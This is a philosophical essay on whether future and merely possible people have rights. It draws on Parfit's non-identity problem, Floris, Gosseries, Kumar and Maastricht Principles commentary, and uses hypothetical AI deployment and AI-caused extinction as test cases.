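Another argument by De George, Beckerman and Pasek bears on late-starting rights. They held that nobody can have a right that is impossible to satisfy. In Beckerman and Pasek's example, a child called Billy has just destroyed another child Tommy's toy. Tommy may have a right to compensation, but not to the toy itself, because it no longer exists. Future people would likewise have no right to oil or clean water that their ancestors had used up. Griffith replies that the test is whether the person with the duty could have met it when it applied to him. The man could easily have left his device at home in 2026, though nobody in 2176 can change the fact that he didn't.

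A duty to Mira before she exists is still strange. Griffith removes the strangeness by appealing to *eternalism*, the theory that past, present and future are equally real. On this view, Mira exists in 2176 in much the way that a town exists a hundred miles away. A house in that town still belongs to its owner while she is travelling, and a stranger standing near it has a duty not to burn it down. For an eternalist, distance in time makes no more difference than distance in space, so the man has a duty in 2026 that corresponds to the right Mira has in 2176.

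Earl objects that this changes the subject, because by "exist" he meant "exist now". Griffith answers that an eternalist can grant that Mira does not exist now and still deny that only those who exist now can have rights. Earl allows that the puzzle might dissolve if eternalism is true. But eternalism is contested. *Presentists* think that only the present is real, and it would be awkward if a company had to settle the nature of time before completing a risk assessment. Gosseries's proposal does not mention eternalism in its premises, though Griffith doubts that anyone who denies the reality of the future can make sense of a relation between the man and a girl whose life never overlaps with his.

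In the original story, future rights give the answer most people would want. The man had a duty in 2026, and he violated Mira's right in 2176 by killing her. When Otto's crew disarms the device, it never hurts her, so the man does not violate that right. If the crew had arrived only in 2175, Mira would have spent seven years living above a live bomb, and she might have had a right not to be exposed to that danger. But they came in 2120, so she was never in danger. The crew may have a complaint, because the man forced them to risk their lives, but Mira seems to have none.

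### Floris: weaker rights that exist now

Floris thinks this gives the wrong result. In his example, the living choose between two climate policies. One would protect people two thousand years from now, and the other would spend the same money on trivial benefits for the living. They choose the trivial benefits, but people a hundred years later solve the problem, so the distant generation escapes the worst of it. Floris thinks the living still wronged that generation by ignoring its claims when they decided.

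He presents the defender of future rights with a dilemma. Either the man does something wrong when he buries the device but does not wrong Mira, or he wrongs her retroactively, once she is born and the device hurts her. The first option means giving up the idea that he can wrong her in 2026. Under the second, whether he wronged her depends on events he cannot control, such as whether anybody digs in the right place in 2120.

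To avoid both, Floris needs someone whom the man can wrong in 2026. He proposes that future people are *expected persons* in 2026, meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He excludes people who will never exist, so Ruth is not an expected person, although nobody in 2026 can tell her from Otto. On his account, having a right means standing in a relation that puts others under a duty, and the holder doesn't have to be able to do anything. It also doesn't matter which individuals the expected persons turn out to be.

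Floris supports this by comparing future people with the dead. When we carry out a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, we respect her although she no longer exists. The comparison helps only up to a point, because she once existed and formed the wishes herself, while Mira has done neither by 2026. He uses it only to show that present existence is not necessary, and someone who thinks we owe the dead nothing will reject even that.

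On his view, the man wrongs the expected villagers of 2176 as soon as he buries the device. The explosion adds a terrible harm to a wrong he has already committed. If the crew disarms the device, they prevent the harm, but he has still wronged the villagers. Many people think about attempts on the living in the same way. If someone shoots at his neighbour and misses, he has wronged her even if she never notices.

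A defender of Gosseries can reply that the neighbour existed when he was shot at. The defender can add that the man is equally blameworthy in both stories, since he did the same thing for the same reasons, and that the stories differ only in whether he has a victim. We can condemn a would-be killer without claiming that he wronged anyone. If that is right, the disarmed device is a less serious problem for future rights than Floris supposes. It strongly supports Floris's view only for those already confident that the man wronged somebody in particular.

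Floris also argues that expected persons have lower moral status than living people, and so weaker rights. In his view, being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, and when one thing gets its value from another as its end, he holds, the end is worth more. For instance, an opportunity to educate a neglected community is valuable because of the education, so providing the education is worth more than having the opportunity.

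This makes no practical difference when the stakes are very unequal. If the man has second thoughts and could dig up the device in an afternoon, Mira's life easily outweighs his afternoon. But suppose removing it in 2026 would certainly kill a technician, and leaving it would kill one person in 2176. Floris's view favours the technician. He likewise favours feeding living people who have long gone without adequate food over climate policy, if the interests on both sides are equally weighty.

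That result, which some readers will welcome, is harder to accept if the man must choose between a one-year timer and a 150-year timer, with one death either way. On this view, other things being equal, setting the longer timer violates a less stringent right. Floris insists that Mira will be the full moral equal of the living once she exists, and that only her standing *in 2026* is lower. But the man chooses in 2026, so on this view her lower standing determines what he owes her. Gosseries's proposal avoids this consequence because Mira's right, once she has it, is an ordinary right like anyone else's.

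Floris does not say how probable a person's existence must be for them to have status. He also leaves open whether status rises with that probability or is the same for everyone above some threshold. The probability that there will be people in 2176 may be high, but a decision that could cause extinction changes the probability on which their status depends.

### What survives if the objection succeeds

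Even if none of these replies works, and future people have no rights that a decision in 2026 could violate, the man still should not have buried the device. Earl distinguishes directed duties from non-directed ones, and counts the duties not to waste water or pollute the environment as non-directed. Steiner and Vallentyne also allow for what they call impersonal duties. Beckerman and Pasek firmly deny that future people have rights, but accept that we have a moral obligation to take their interests into account.

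An undirected duty not to plant bombs applies easily to both versions of the story. The man breaks this duty in 2026 whether or not Otto's crew ever finds the device, and we can say so without a theory of time or a threshold of probability. Earl also suggests that duties to living people can have good effects on the future, but those duties do not cover this case, because the device will not hurt anyone who is alive when the man buries it.

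If the objection is right, then after the explosion Mira's father can call the man a murderer and say that he broke one of the most serious moral rules, but he cannot say that the man owed it to Mira not to kill her. Many people would find that very hard to believe, which is probably the best reason to keep looking for a reply to the objection.

Beckerman and Pasek also concluded that if future people have no rights, their interests cannot trump those of the living. This doesn't automatically follow, because ordinary benefits can also fail to outweigh a duty owed to no one in particular. A government could ban burying bombs with long timers in all circumstances without first deciding whether the ban protects anyone's rights.

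The objection also does not stop future people from counting as affected parties. An assessor only needs to predict that people will live on the field in 2176 and that an explosion would hurt them, which does not require them to have interests now. Earl himself accepts that statements about harm in the distant future can be true even though the people concerned do not exist today.

A successful objection would weaken legal claims more. A lawyer who went to court in 2026 on behalf of Mira, as a present holder of moral rights, would have no client. The lawyer could still ask the court to enforce an undirected duty like the one in the German constitution, if the court's rules let her bring the case. If future rights of the kind Gosseries describes are possible, she could also read the Maastricht Principles as recognising rights that people will have once they are born, together with duties that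 already apply.

Woods argues that bringing future people into the community of rights-holders is a political task as much as a philosophical one. Eighteenth-century declarations of rights left out women and enslaved Africans, and the list of recognised rights grew as excluded groups won recognition. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft could argue on her own behalf that women had the same qualities for which men claimed their rights. People born in 2168 will have those qualities too, but they cannot argue for their rights until long after people alive today have made their decisions.

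## When present decisions determine who will be born

The man who buried a bomb in 2026 told nobody, and for 150 years it did not affect how anyone lived. Mira's parents would have met and had the same daughter without it. The bomb therefore made her worse off by killing her before she turned nine. A national AI policy, by contrast, changes how millions of people live from the start, so it soon changes who is born. This poses a problem for future people's rights even if the non-existence objection fails.

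The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the *non-identity problem*. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), he starts from the fact that each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few seconds later, the sperm would almost certainly have been different, and a month later the egg would have been different too. Parfit relies on the month because people may disagree about whether a child from the same egg and another sperm would still have been you. He concludes that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed.

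Fairly small changes to people's lives are enough to change who is born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

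### Fast and slow deployment

Suppose that in December 2026 a government has to decide how quickly to bring advanced AI into its economy. Under fast deployment, firms and public services can replace staff with AI systems as soon as they like, while slow deployment requires them to test each system for several years first.

Lena is twenty-four and works in a call centre. Under fast deployment, the centre closes in 2028 and she moves to another city, where she meets a man and they have a daughter. The daughter has a son, Otto, in 2071. Under slow deployment, Lena keeps her job and marries a colleague. They have children, but that daughter and Otto are never born.

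Couples who would stay together under either policy are also affected. One couple puts off having a baby for six months while the father retrains, so they have a different baby. Migration has the same effect on a larger scale. When a region loses its jobs in 2028, many of its young adults leave and settle down with people they would not otherwise have met.

At first, almost the same babies would be born under either policy, because they had already been conceived when the government decided. But the children who exist under only one policy grow up and have children of their own. Parfit thinks it is plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. By about 2126, few people alive, and perhaps none, would have existed under both.

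Suppose the government chooses fast deployment and it goes badly, though not catastrophically. Goods are cheaper for thirty years. But hospitals and water companies come to depend on systems that nobody knows how to repair, and these systems often fail from the 2060s onward. Otto grows up with unsafe water and dies ten years earlier than people would have under slow deployment. Still, he has friends and work he enjoys, and he is glad to be alive.

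Hanna, who was six when the government decided, can complain that slow deployment would have given her a better old age, but Otto cannot make a similar complaint because under slow deployment he would never have been born.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leaves Otto without a complaint needs five premises:

1. Otto and the others born later under fast deployment would never have existed under slow deployment.
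2. Their lives are worth living, so existing is not worse for them than never existing.
3. A decision harms people only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. A decision wrongs people only if it harms them.
5. A decision is wrong only if it wrongs somebody.

Fast deployment therefore did not wrong Otto or anyone else who owes their existence to it. If it had also left Hanna and everyone else alive at the time slightly better off, it would not have been wrong at all, even if later people's lives were barely worth living. Most people who consider the case find this very hard to accept.

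Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) discusses the philosopher David Boonin's version of a case in which a wealthy society adopts a risky energy policy to live slightly better, and five hundred years later toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people. Boonin accepts that the policy is permissible. He admits that this is hard to say, but he thinks every alternative is even less plausible. He compares such choices to failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people think is not wrong, though giving would be better.

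Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This reply is convincing when the alternative has no downside. But slow deployment could delay treatments that living patients need, so Parfit's principle would not settle that choice on its own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Melinda Roberts accepts the biology but thinks the argument misuses probability. In 2026 Otto was extremely unlikely ever to exist, and his chance, *p*, was the same whichever policy the government chose. Suppose his life would score 60 under fast deployment and 90 under slow, where never existing counts as zero. His expected well-being is then 60*p* under fast deployment and 90*p* under slow, so fast deployment gave him worse prospects when the government chose it. But the difference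 is only 30*p*, and it is doubtful that such a small expected loss explains why the decision seems seriously wrong.

### Harm as falling below a threshold

Lukas Meyer argues that a decision can harm people without making them worse off. On his threshold account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a government can harm Otto by causing him to exist below a standard that everyone has a claim to, such as being able to meet their basic needs. The account also requires that he would not be in this state if the government had not acted and, if some harm was unavoidable, that the government failed to minimise it. Otto's life has to be compared only with how well off he ought to be, not with never existing.

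Woods reports that Derek Bell applies the same idea to human rights. People today have a duty not to create conditions in which future people would probably fall below a critical threshold. Otto's unsafe water plausibly puts him below it, so he has a complaint even though he owes his existence to the policy that ruined the water.

Woods doubts that this escapes the problem. She argues that we can call the decision wrong only by comparing it with a course of action that would have kept people above the threshold, which brings back the comparison Bell wanted to avoid. She is right that there has to be an alternative, since the government could hardly be at fault without one. But Bell's reply seems to survive this objection, because we are then comparing two policies, and Otto does not have to be better off under the other one.

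She also reports two practical worries from Jonas Brännmark. The first is that standards change. Few people now would accept what passed for adequate control of infectious disease in the nineteenth century, so an assessor in 2026 cannot be sure where people in 2071 will set the threshold. The second is that later governments will strongly influence who falls below it. If a government in 2055 could have repaired the water system but spent the money on a stadium instead, it shares the blame.

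A different objection is that Otto might waive his right. Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive and denied that she had wronged him. Parfit thinks that someone like this can waive any right to a better start. But he concedes that we cannot assume everyone affected by a policy would react this way, so rights may still provide some objection to it. David Velleman goes further and denies that being glad to be born waives any right.

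The threshold account may also imply that too many people have done wrong. Otto's parents knew that the water was unsafe when they had him, so they too brought him into existence below the threshold, but few would say that they wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a starker case, in which an enslaved couple have a child who is certain to be born a slave. One could distinguish the government from Otto's parents by saying that the government exploited later people to benefit its own voters, while the parents gained nothing of this kind.

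### A decent future that could have been far better

Suppose instead that fast deployment turns out well. In 2176 everyone has safe water, good schools and a vote, and they live longer and more comfortably than people did in 2026. But under slow deployment, the people of 2176 would have been free of cancer and dementia and had forty more healthy years, while people in the 2030s would have given up only a few conveniences.

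The government still seems to have chosen badly, but on the threshold account no one in 2176 is harmed, because they are all well above any reasonable minimum. Parfit described a similar case, which he called Lesser Depletion. A community uses up its resources for small benefits to itself. People living more than two centuries later are much better off than the community was, but far worse off than people would have been if the community had conserved its resources. He believed that no plausible theory of rights would give these people a right to an even higher quality of life.

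The second part of Meyer's account covers some losses above the threshold. If a thief takes a rich man's new convertible, the man still lives far above any minimum, but the thief has clearly harmed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests a *disjunctive* notion of harm, under which people are harmed if they fall below the threshold or if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. The second condition protects Hanna, who would have existed under either policy, but not the people of 2176, who would not have existed under the other policy.

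Raising the threshold doesn't help much either. Everyone in 2176 might be equally well off, in which case nobody would fall below a threshold set at the average for their contemporaries. They already exceed the living standard of the people who made the decision, so they would clear a threshold set there too. Setting it at the best life that any available policy would have produced for somebody would condemn fast deployment, but only by turning a right to a decent minimum into a duty to do as much good as possible. Parfit notes that William Godwin treated people's rights this way, and that most believers in rights would not follow him.

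The threshold reply therefore works best for the harms that human rights assessments already cover, such as hunger, preventable disease or the loss of basic freedoms. It does not count even a very large loss as a harm if the people affected still live decently.

### Wronging people whoever they turn out to be

Rahul Kumar holds that a decision can wrong people without harming them. Suppose an airline clerk refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the clerk still wronged him. Smith would have existed either way, though, so the example alone doesn't show that the government wronged Otto.

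Kumar's view is a form of *contractualism*, the view that people owe it to one another to follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. He applies it to kinds of person, or standpoints, as well as to known individuals. In 2026 the government could predict that somebody in 2071 would have to rely on whatever water system it left behind. Anyone in that position would have good reason to object to being put in serious danger for the sake of trivial benefits to people alive in 2026. If the government ignored this reason, it wronged whoever ended up in that position, in this case Otto.

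Floris answers the non-identity problem in the same way and quotes Kumar's claim that a person's "token identity is irrelevant" to what others owe her. The claim fits his theory of expected persons, in which individual identities do not matter.

It remains unclear whether concern for a standpoint can become a complaint by a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an infertility treatment with harmful side effects. Anyone would prefer to avoid the side effects, but a child born because of the treatment could not have existed without it. Similarly, slow deployment would have protected whoever relied on the water in 2071, but that person would not have been Otto.

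Parfit's 2017 essay contains an argument against both Meyer's and Kumar's replies. Sarah has a condition that means any child of hers will die at forty, after a life well worth living. She has a child, and most people think this is permissible. Clare has the same condition, but hers will disappear in two months. If she waited, she could have a different child who would live to eighty. She refuses to wait and has a child who will die at forty. Most people think Clare acts wrongly, but she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Parfit concludes that Clare's act must be wrong because of what she could have done for someone else, rather than because of its effect on her child.

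Wherever we set the threshold, both children are above it or both are below it. A defender of Meyer could reply that both mothers harm their children but only Sarah has a good enough excuse, since her alternative was to have no child at all. Kumar could reply that Clare wrongs her child by giving too little weight to his early death. But both replies make the wrong to Clare's child depend on whether she could have had another child instead, and it is odd that he should have a complaint about that.

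According to Woods, Gosseries avoids the non-identity problem by relying on duties to people whose lives overlap. The government must not make it impossible for Hanna to meet her own obligations to those who come after her, and they in turn must do the same for the next generation. Hanna exists under both policies, so the problem does not affect what the government owes her. The argument is robust, but it protects Otto only indirectly, through a duty the government owes to Hanna. Woods also doubts that people have a human right to the means of fulfilling their obligations.

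### What the Maastricht Commentary answers

Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, write that our inability to identify the individuals who will live in the future does not rule out human rights duties towards them. They cite Parfit on the non-identity problem in a footnote to this claim.

They are right about unknown identity, as Feinberg's comparison with shadowy forms in the distance suggested. But those figures exist whether or not anyone throws a bomb toward them, whereas Otto exists only because the government chose fast deployment. The sentence in the Commentary covers the fact that his identity was unknown in 2026, but not the fact that it depended on the government's decision.

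Basson and colleagues add that we can specify a class of future people, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. This shows that we can have duties to people we cannot name. But that description will refer to different people under different policies. Parfit describes a general who is always on the winning side, either because he wins his battles or because he defects whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, a policy can make "the residents of Mumbai" better off either by improving particular people's lives or by causing different, more fortunate people to live there. If a government rejects a policy that would have helped only in the second way, its choice makes no actual resident worse off.

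The Commentary does contain the beginnings of a better answer. It argues that duties follow if we can foresee that future people will be denied fundamental rights unless we refrain from certain conduct. This is close to the threshold account, because it compares people's lives with a standard rather than with what they would otherwise have had. If lawyers understand harm in this way, the Principles can protect Otto from unsafe water even though he would not exist without fast deployment. They would not help the comfortable people of 2176, but human rights law does not promise living people the best possible lives either.

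### Comparing outcomes instead of people

Parfit's own solution, in 1984, was a principle that doesn't require a victim. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it would be worse if those who lived had a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This claim, which he called Q, is *impersonal* because it ranks outcomes regardless of whether either is worse for anyone in particular. Q easily explains what is wrong with Clare's choice, and it favours slow deployment in both versions of the story.

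To test whether identity matters, Parfit imagined two medical programmes, of which a health service can afford only one. One would treat pregnant women and so prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 different children would be born each year without the disability. Cancelling the treatment programme would make particular children worse off, while cancelling the advice programme would make nobody worse off. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile, which he called the No-Difference View. He later acknowledged that many people disagree, including some who think we have weaker reasons to prevent a bad outcome when it is worse for no one.

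If Parfit is right, the government had a strong reason to choose slow deployment, but that reason supports an undirected duty and does not depend on any right of Otto's. Such a duty may be enough for an assessor comparing two policies, who can ask how people in 2126 would fare under each without identifying them. A court would need more than an undirected duty to give Otto a remedy.

Impersonal views also face a serious problem when the number of people changes. Parfit thinks we can ignore effects on numbers that we cannot predict, but some policies will predictably lead to larger or smaller populations, and Q does not apply to them. An obvious way to extend Q is the total view, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being. A world of ten billion people with excellent lives, each scoring 80, totals 800 billion. A world of a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each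 scoring 1, totals 1,000 billion, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

Ranking outcomes by average well-being avoids that result but implies that it is bad to have a very happy child if everyone else is happier still. Another proposal counts a life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some critical level, say 10. A hundred people at 5 then contribute minus 500, since each falls 5 points short, while ten people in misery at minus 20 contribute minus 300, since each falls 30 points short. Adding the ten therefore ranks as better than adding the hundred, even though the hundred have lives worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this implication the *sadistic conclusion*.

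Some philosophers now think that the repugnant conclusion is less repugnant than it looks, or that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. Parfit came to regard his impersonal approach as a mistake. In the essay he left unfinished when he died in 2017, he argued that one outcome can be better than another because it would benefit people more, even if the benefits would go to different people. He hoped that such a principle would solve the non-identity problem and help avoid the repugnant conclusion.

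An assessor comparing fast and slow deployment can set aside much of this dispute if both policies would lead to populations of roughly the same size, but not if one carries a greater risk of human extinction, because the comparison might then be between ten billion people and none.

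## Extinction: whether anyone is left to be wronged

Suppose a company deploys an AI model in December 2026 and sets off a chain of events that kills everyone in 2060. Ruth would have been born in 2071 if humanity had survived. Extinction costs the world her whole life, and the lives of everyone else who would have come after 2060, but it is hard to say how the company could have wronged her:

1. An act violates a right only if the holder of that right exists at some time.
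2. After the extinction in 2060, no further people ever exist.
3. Ruth would have been born after 2060, so she never exists.
4. Therefore, preventing her existence violates no right of hers.

The replies to the non-existence objection do not work for extinction. Gosseries could say that the man with the bomb violated Mira's right in 2176 because she was alive then to have one. Ruth is never born, so she never has a right that could be violated. Eternalism doesn't help either, because it holds that Mira exists at a later time, but Ruth exists at no time. The threshold account of harm compares the life someone has with a decent minimum, and Ruth has no life to compare.

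The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", which excludes people whom extinction would prevent from existing. They also require a strong approach to precaution when conduct threatens irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. Together, the two provisions have the strange result that a disaster leaving ten thousand survivors on a ruined planet could violate the rights of their descendants for centuries, while one leaving no survivors would violate nobody's rights after the last death.

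The drafters can hardly have wanted that. A lawyer could answer that nobody in 2026 knows whether humanity will survive, so a government must treat later generations as people who will exist. This is a sensible rule for making the decision, but if humanity goes extinct, it doesn't identify anyone whose rights the company violated.

### Hare on counting only actual people

In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) argues against the idea that people who never exist cannot matter. On the view he calls *moral actualism*, only an act's effects on actual people determine its moral status. One of his objections is that, on this view, an act's moral status can depend on whether anyone performs it.

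Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for two years in constant pain. If they have the child, he is actual, so his pain counts and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, he is never actual, so his pain doesn't count and they had no reason on his account to hold back. They would have to know whether they were going to have the child before they could work out whether having him would be wrong.

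Extinction raises a similar problem. If the company holds back and humanity survives, Ruth is born, and her good life counts in favour of having held back. If the company goes ahead and everyone dies, Ruth never exists, so an actualist does not count the life she would have had. Going ahead would therefore remove one of the objections to going ahead. An assessor who has to fill in a form beforehand cannot apply this rule, because whether Ruth counts depends on what the company decides.

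This is a good reason not to ignore merely possible people, but it falls well short of giving Ruth a right. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) discusses the *procreation asymmetry*, a common view that the philosopher Johann Frick relies on. On this view, we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. Because the couple's case involves a terrible life and Ruth's life would have been good, someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree with Hare about the couple and still deny that the company had any reason, for Ruth's sake, to let her be born.

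### A claim to be brought into existence

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist like Kumar, argues on several grounds that nobody has a claim to be created. T. M. Scanlon, who developed contractualism, allows people to reject a principle only for reasons of their own, so nobody can object merely that the universe would contain less happiness. Finneron-Burns asks who could object to a principle that permits people not to create Ruth. If people act on that permission, Ruth never exists, so she bears no burden from it. Finneron-Burns also draws on the philosopher Rivka Weinberg's idea that existence is a precondition for having interests rather than one of them.

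Beard and Kaczmarek answer her with an idea from Parfit's last essay, that existing can be *good for* Ruth without being *better for* her than never existing, since there is no condition she would otherwise have been in. The company therefore chooses between an outcome that would be good for her and one that would not. They argue that a contractualist can treat failing to give a benefit, as well as imposing a burden, as grounds for complaint. The complaint comes from Ruth in the outcome where she lives and is glad of it. They reply to Weinberg that a life of misery would clearly be against someone's interests, although that person, too, would have no interests without existing, so what matters is the kind of life the person would have.

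Finneron-Burns also warns that such claims would paralyse us, because almost anything we do prevents some possible person from being born. If two people went to the cinema instead of conceiving a child, they would wrong that child, and "even basic, everyday activities would be morally wrong".

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that claims to existence need not weigh as much as other claims. We could give priority to people who would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. They also suggest that people reject a duty to have children partly because prospective parents have an interest in deciding for themselves. A woman who doesn't want a baby has a very strong claim to be left alone, but an AI company has no comparable interest in deciding whether humanity continues.

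Giving Ruth's claim less weight makes it easier to accept but also less useful. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, only individuals' own reasons can count against a principle, so trillions of weak claims like Ruth's cannot add up to a strong one. Suppose the company could avoid the risk by delaying a medical system for five years, but a living patient would die without it. If the patient's claim takes priority over Ruth's, it also takes priority over the claim of everyone else who would have been born after 2060, because each claim is compared with the patient's separately.

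Calling this claim a right also raises a problem. Even in the best possible future, only a tiny fraction of the people who could exist ever will. For every child born in 2071, the same parents could have conceived countless others, each with as good a claim as Ruth. If they all had a right to exist, people would unavoidably violate that right on a vast scale, even in a peaceful and flourishing world.

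Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a contractualist can legitimately deny existential claims, but that this is only one of several legitimate positions. That seems right, because Scanlon's theory allows Ruth's interests to count, but nobody has shown that she has a right to be born.

### When an act lowers the odds of existing

Floris's theory of expected persons depends on what we can expect in 2026, not on who turns out to exist. That might seem to avoid the problem, but extinction raises a difficulty that follows from his definition and that he doesn't discuss. Although he lists AI misalignment among the risks that could determine whether distant people exist at all, he tests the theory on climate policies, which people two thousand years from now live to experience.

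He defines expected persons as people with a sufficient probability of existing. Suppose that 50 per cent is sufficient, and that in 2026 there is a 90 per cent chance that people will be alive in 2176. The company then deploys a model that lowers the chance to 40 per cent. If we go by the odds after deployment, the people of 2176 are no longer expected persons, and the company owes them nothing. If it had deployed a safer model that lowered the chance to 60 per cent, they would still have claims against the company.

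Using degrees instead of a threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. If people's status rises and falls with their probability of existing, the company weakens their claims when it lowers that probability from 90 to 40 per cent. If it made extinction certain, they would have no claims at all. Either way, people who do more to endanger humanity face weaker objections from those they endanger.

The best reply is to assess the probability as it stands before the act. While the company is deliberating, the chance is still 90 per cent, and the company must respect the claims that people have then. We treat living people the same way. A poisoner cannot argue that his victim lost her right to life because she was unlikely to survive after drinking the tea. This reply also fits Floris's view that a wrong takes place at the time of the act, whatever happens later.

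Basing future people's status on how likely they were to exist before a decision works well for a single decision but less well for several. Suppose four companies deploy dangerous models one after another, each lowering the chance of survival by 15 percentage points, so that the first starts from 90 per cent and the fourth from 45. The fourth company would owe the people of 2176 nothing, because its rivals had already made their existence too unlikely for them to count. We could instead use the probability that they would exist if every company had behaved properly, but then their status would no longer depend on how likely they really are to exist, as the rule intended.

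If humanity goes extinct in 2060, all the people whom the company expected to exist in 2176 turn out to be merely possible people, whom Floris excludes. Perhaps they never had any status, in which case the company wronged them only if humanity survived. The wrong would then depend on luck, which Floris wanted to avoid. Or perhaps they had rights in 2026 even though they never exist. This answer suits his theory better, since he thinks we can have duties to distant people who may never exist. But he would still need to show that those duties include letting them exist, as well as treating them decently if they do.

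### The people whom extinction would kill

None of this affects the claims of people who are alive when the disaster happens. They have a right to life. If it happened in 2060, there would be about ten billion of them, according to United Nations projections, including Hanna, who would be about forty.

Many of the others would not have been born when the company made its decision. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continues, nearly 4.3 billion people will be born in the 33 years between the start of 2027 and the start of 2060. Some of them would die of other causes first, and birth rates may change, but the extinction could kill up to about 4 billion people who were unborn in December 2026, or about two in every five of the dead.

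Ines is one of them. She is born in 2045 and dies at fifteen. Unlike Ruth, she exists, so she can hold a right, and the Maastricht definition includes her. On Gosseries's view, she has a right to life from birth, and the company's duty not to endanger it already applied in 2026. For Floris, she was an expected person when the company decided.

Even if the deployment changed who was born, so that Ines owes her existence to it, the threshold account gives her a complaint, because being killed at fifteen clearly falls below a decent minimum. And if someone could shut the system down in 2055, when Ines is already ten, but keeps it running, that decision makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

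The number of victims born after the decision depends heavily on when extinction happens. If it came at the start of 2030, about 390 million of them could be among the dead, less than a tenth of the figure for 2060. If it came the day after deployment, there would be almost none. A sooner extinction is not a smaller wrong, but an assessor who counts only the present population would miss billions of victims of a disaster a few decades away.

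### An end without killing

Suppose instead that someone uses AI to design a virus that makes everyone infertile in 2030 but has no other symptoms, so nobody dies early. Hanna is nine or ten when it spreads and lives to ninety. The last human dies around 2140.

Ruth is no better placed to complain in this story, but living people are. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to found a family, and the virus takes that possibility away from everyone who might have wanted children. It also harms people who never wanted them, because as the youngest people grow old, there is nobody to run the hospitals, grow food or keep the water clean. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) treats security as including being able to rely on having basic goods in the future, as well as having them now. On this view, the virus damages Hanna's security long before she goes without anything.

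The position changes if people choose to have no children. McKinnon imagines the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group that encourages people not to reproduce, persuading most of the world. Humanity would be close to extinction within a century. She argues that if individuals had duties matching everyone's right to security, people who chose not to have children would violate other people's rights, and even their own. She finds this hard to accept because the freedom not to have children is a central liberty. The few children still being born might have a complaint about the world their elders left them, but the adults who freely chose that outcome would not.

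### What the living would lose

The deaths alone don't seem to explain why extinction would be so terrible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference is that other people will outlive them.

McKinnon recounts how Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the last one per cent is 82 million deaths, a terrible number but a small part of the total. If Parfit is right, something other than these deaths must explain why the difference between the two wars is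 so large.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the positions into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for instance through killing. Defenders of *further-loss views* think the end of humanity is an additional loss. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity did not continue. Torres examines what each view would imply if a superintelligent AI with the wrong values wiped us out.

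Finneron-Burns gives an equivalence account. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it prevents people from being born, ends civilisation, causes suffering and death, or traumatises those who know the end is coming. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, because they give living people reasons to object on their own behalf. Those reasons are enough to condemn any AI disaster that kills people, without a theory of rights for the unborn.

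But Finneron-Burns cannot easily explain the gap that Parfit saw. If only suffering, early death and trauma matter, a long catastrophe that kills almost everyone painfully may well be worse than a sudden extinction, even if it leaves half a million survivors whose descendants eventually rebuild. She could accept this, and someone who attaches no value to humanity's continuation may agree. Most people, however, would probably choose the catastrophe that leaves survivors, and not only for the survivors' sake.

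Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would also be a loss for the living, because much of what gives our lives value depends on people who don't exist yet. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks that many of us would lose interest in what we were doing. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to produce a cure, and Scheffler suspects that even everyday pleasures would suffer. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in one specific sense, we care more about humanity's survival than about our own.

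This would give Hanna a complaint even if the world ended just after she died of old age. But an AI catastrophe might come without warning, and then nobody would lose heart beforehand. Scheffler could reply that the researcher's work was wasted whether or not she knew. That is plausible for medical research, but less so for playing the piano or having lunch with a friend, which don't need a future to be worthwhile.

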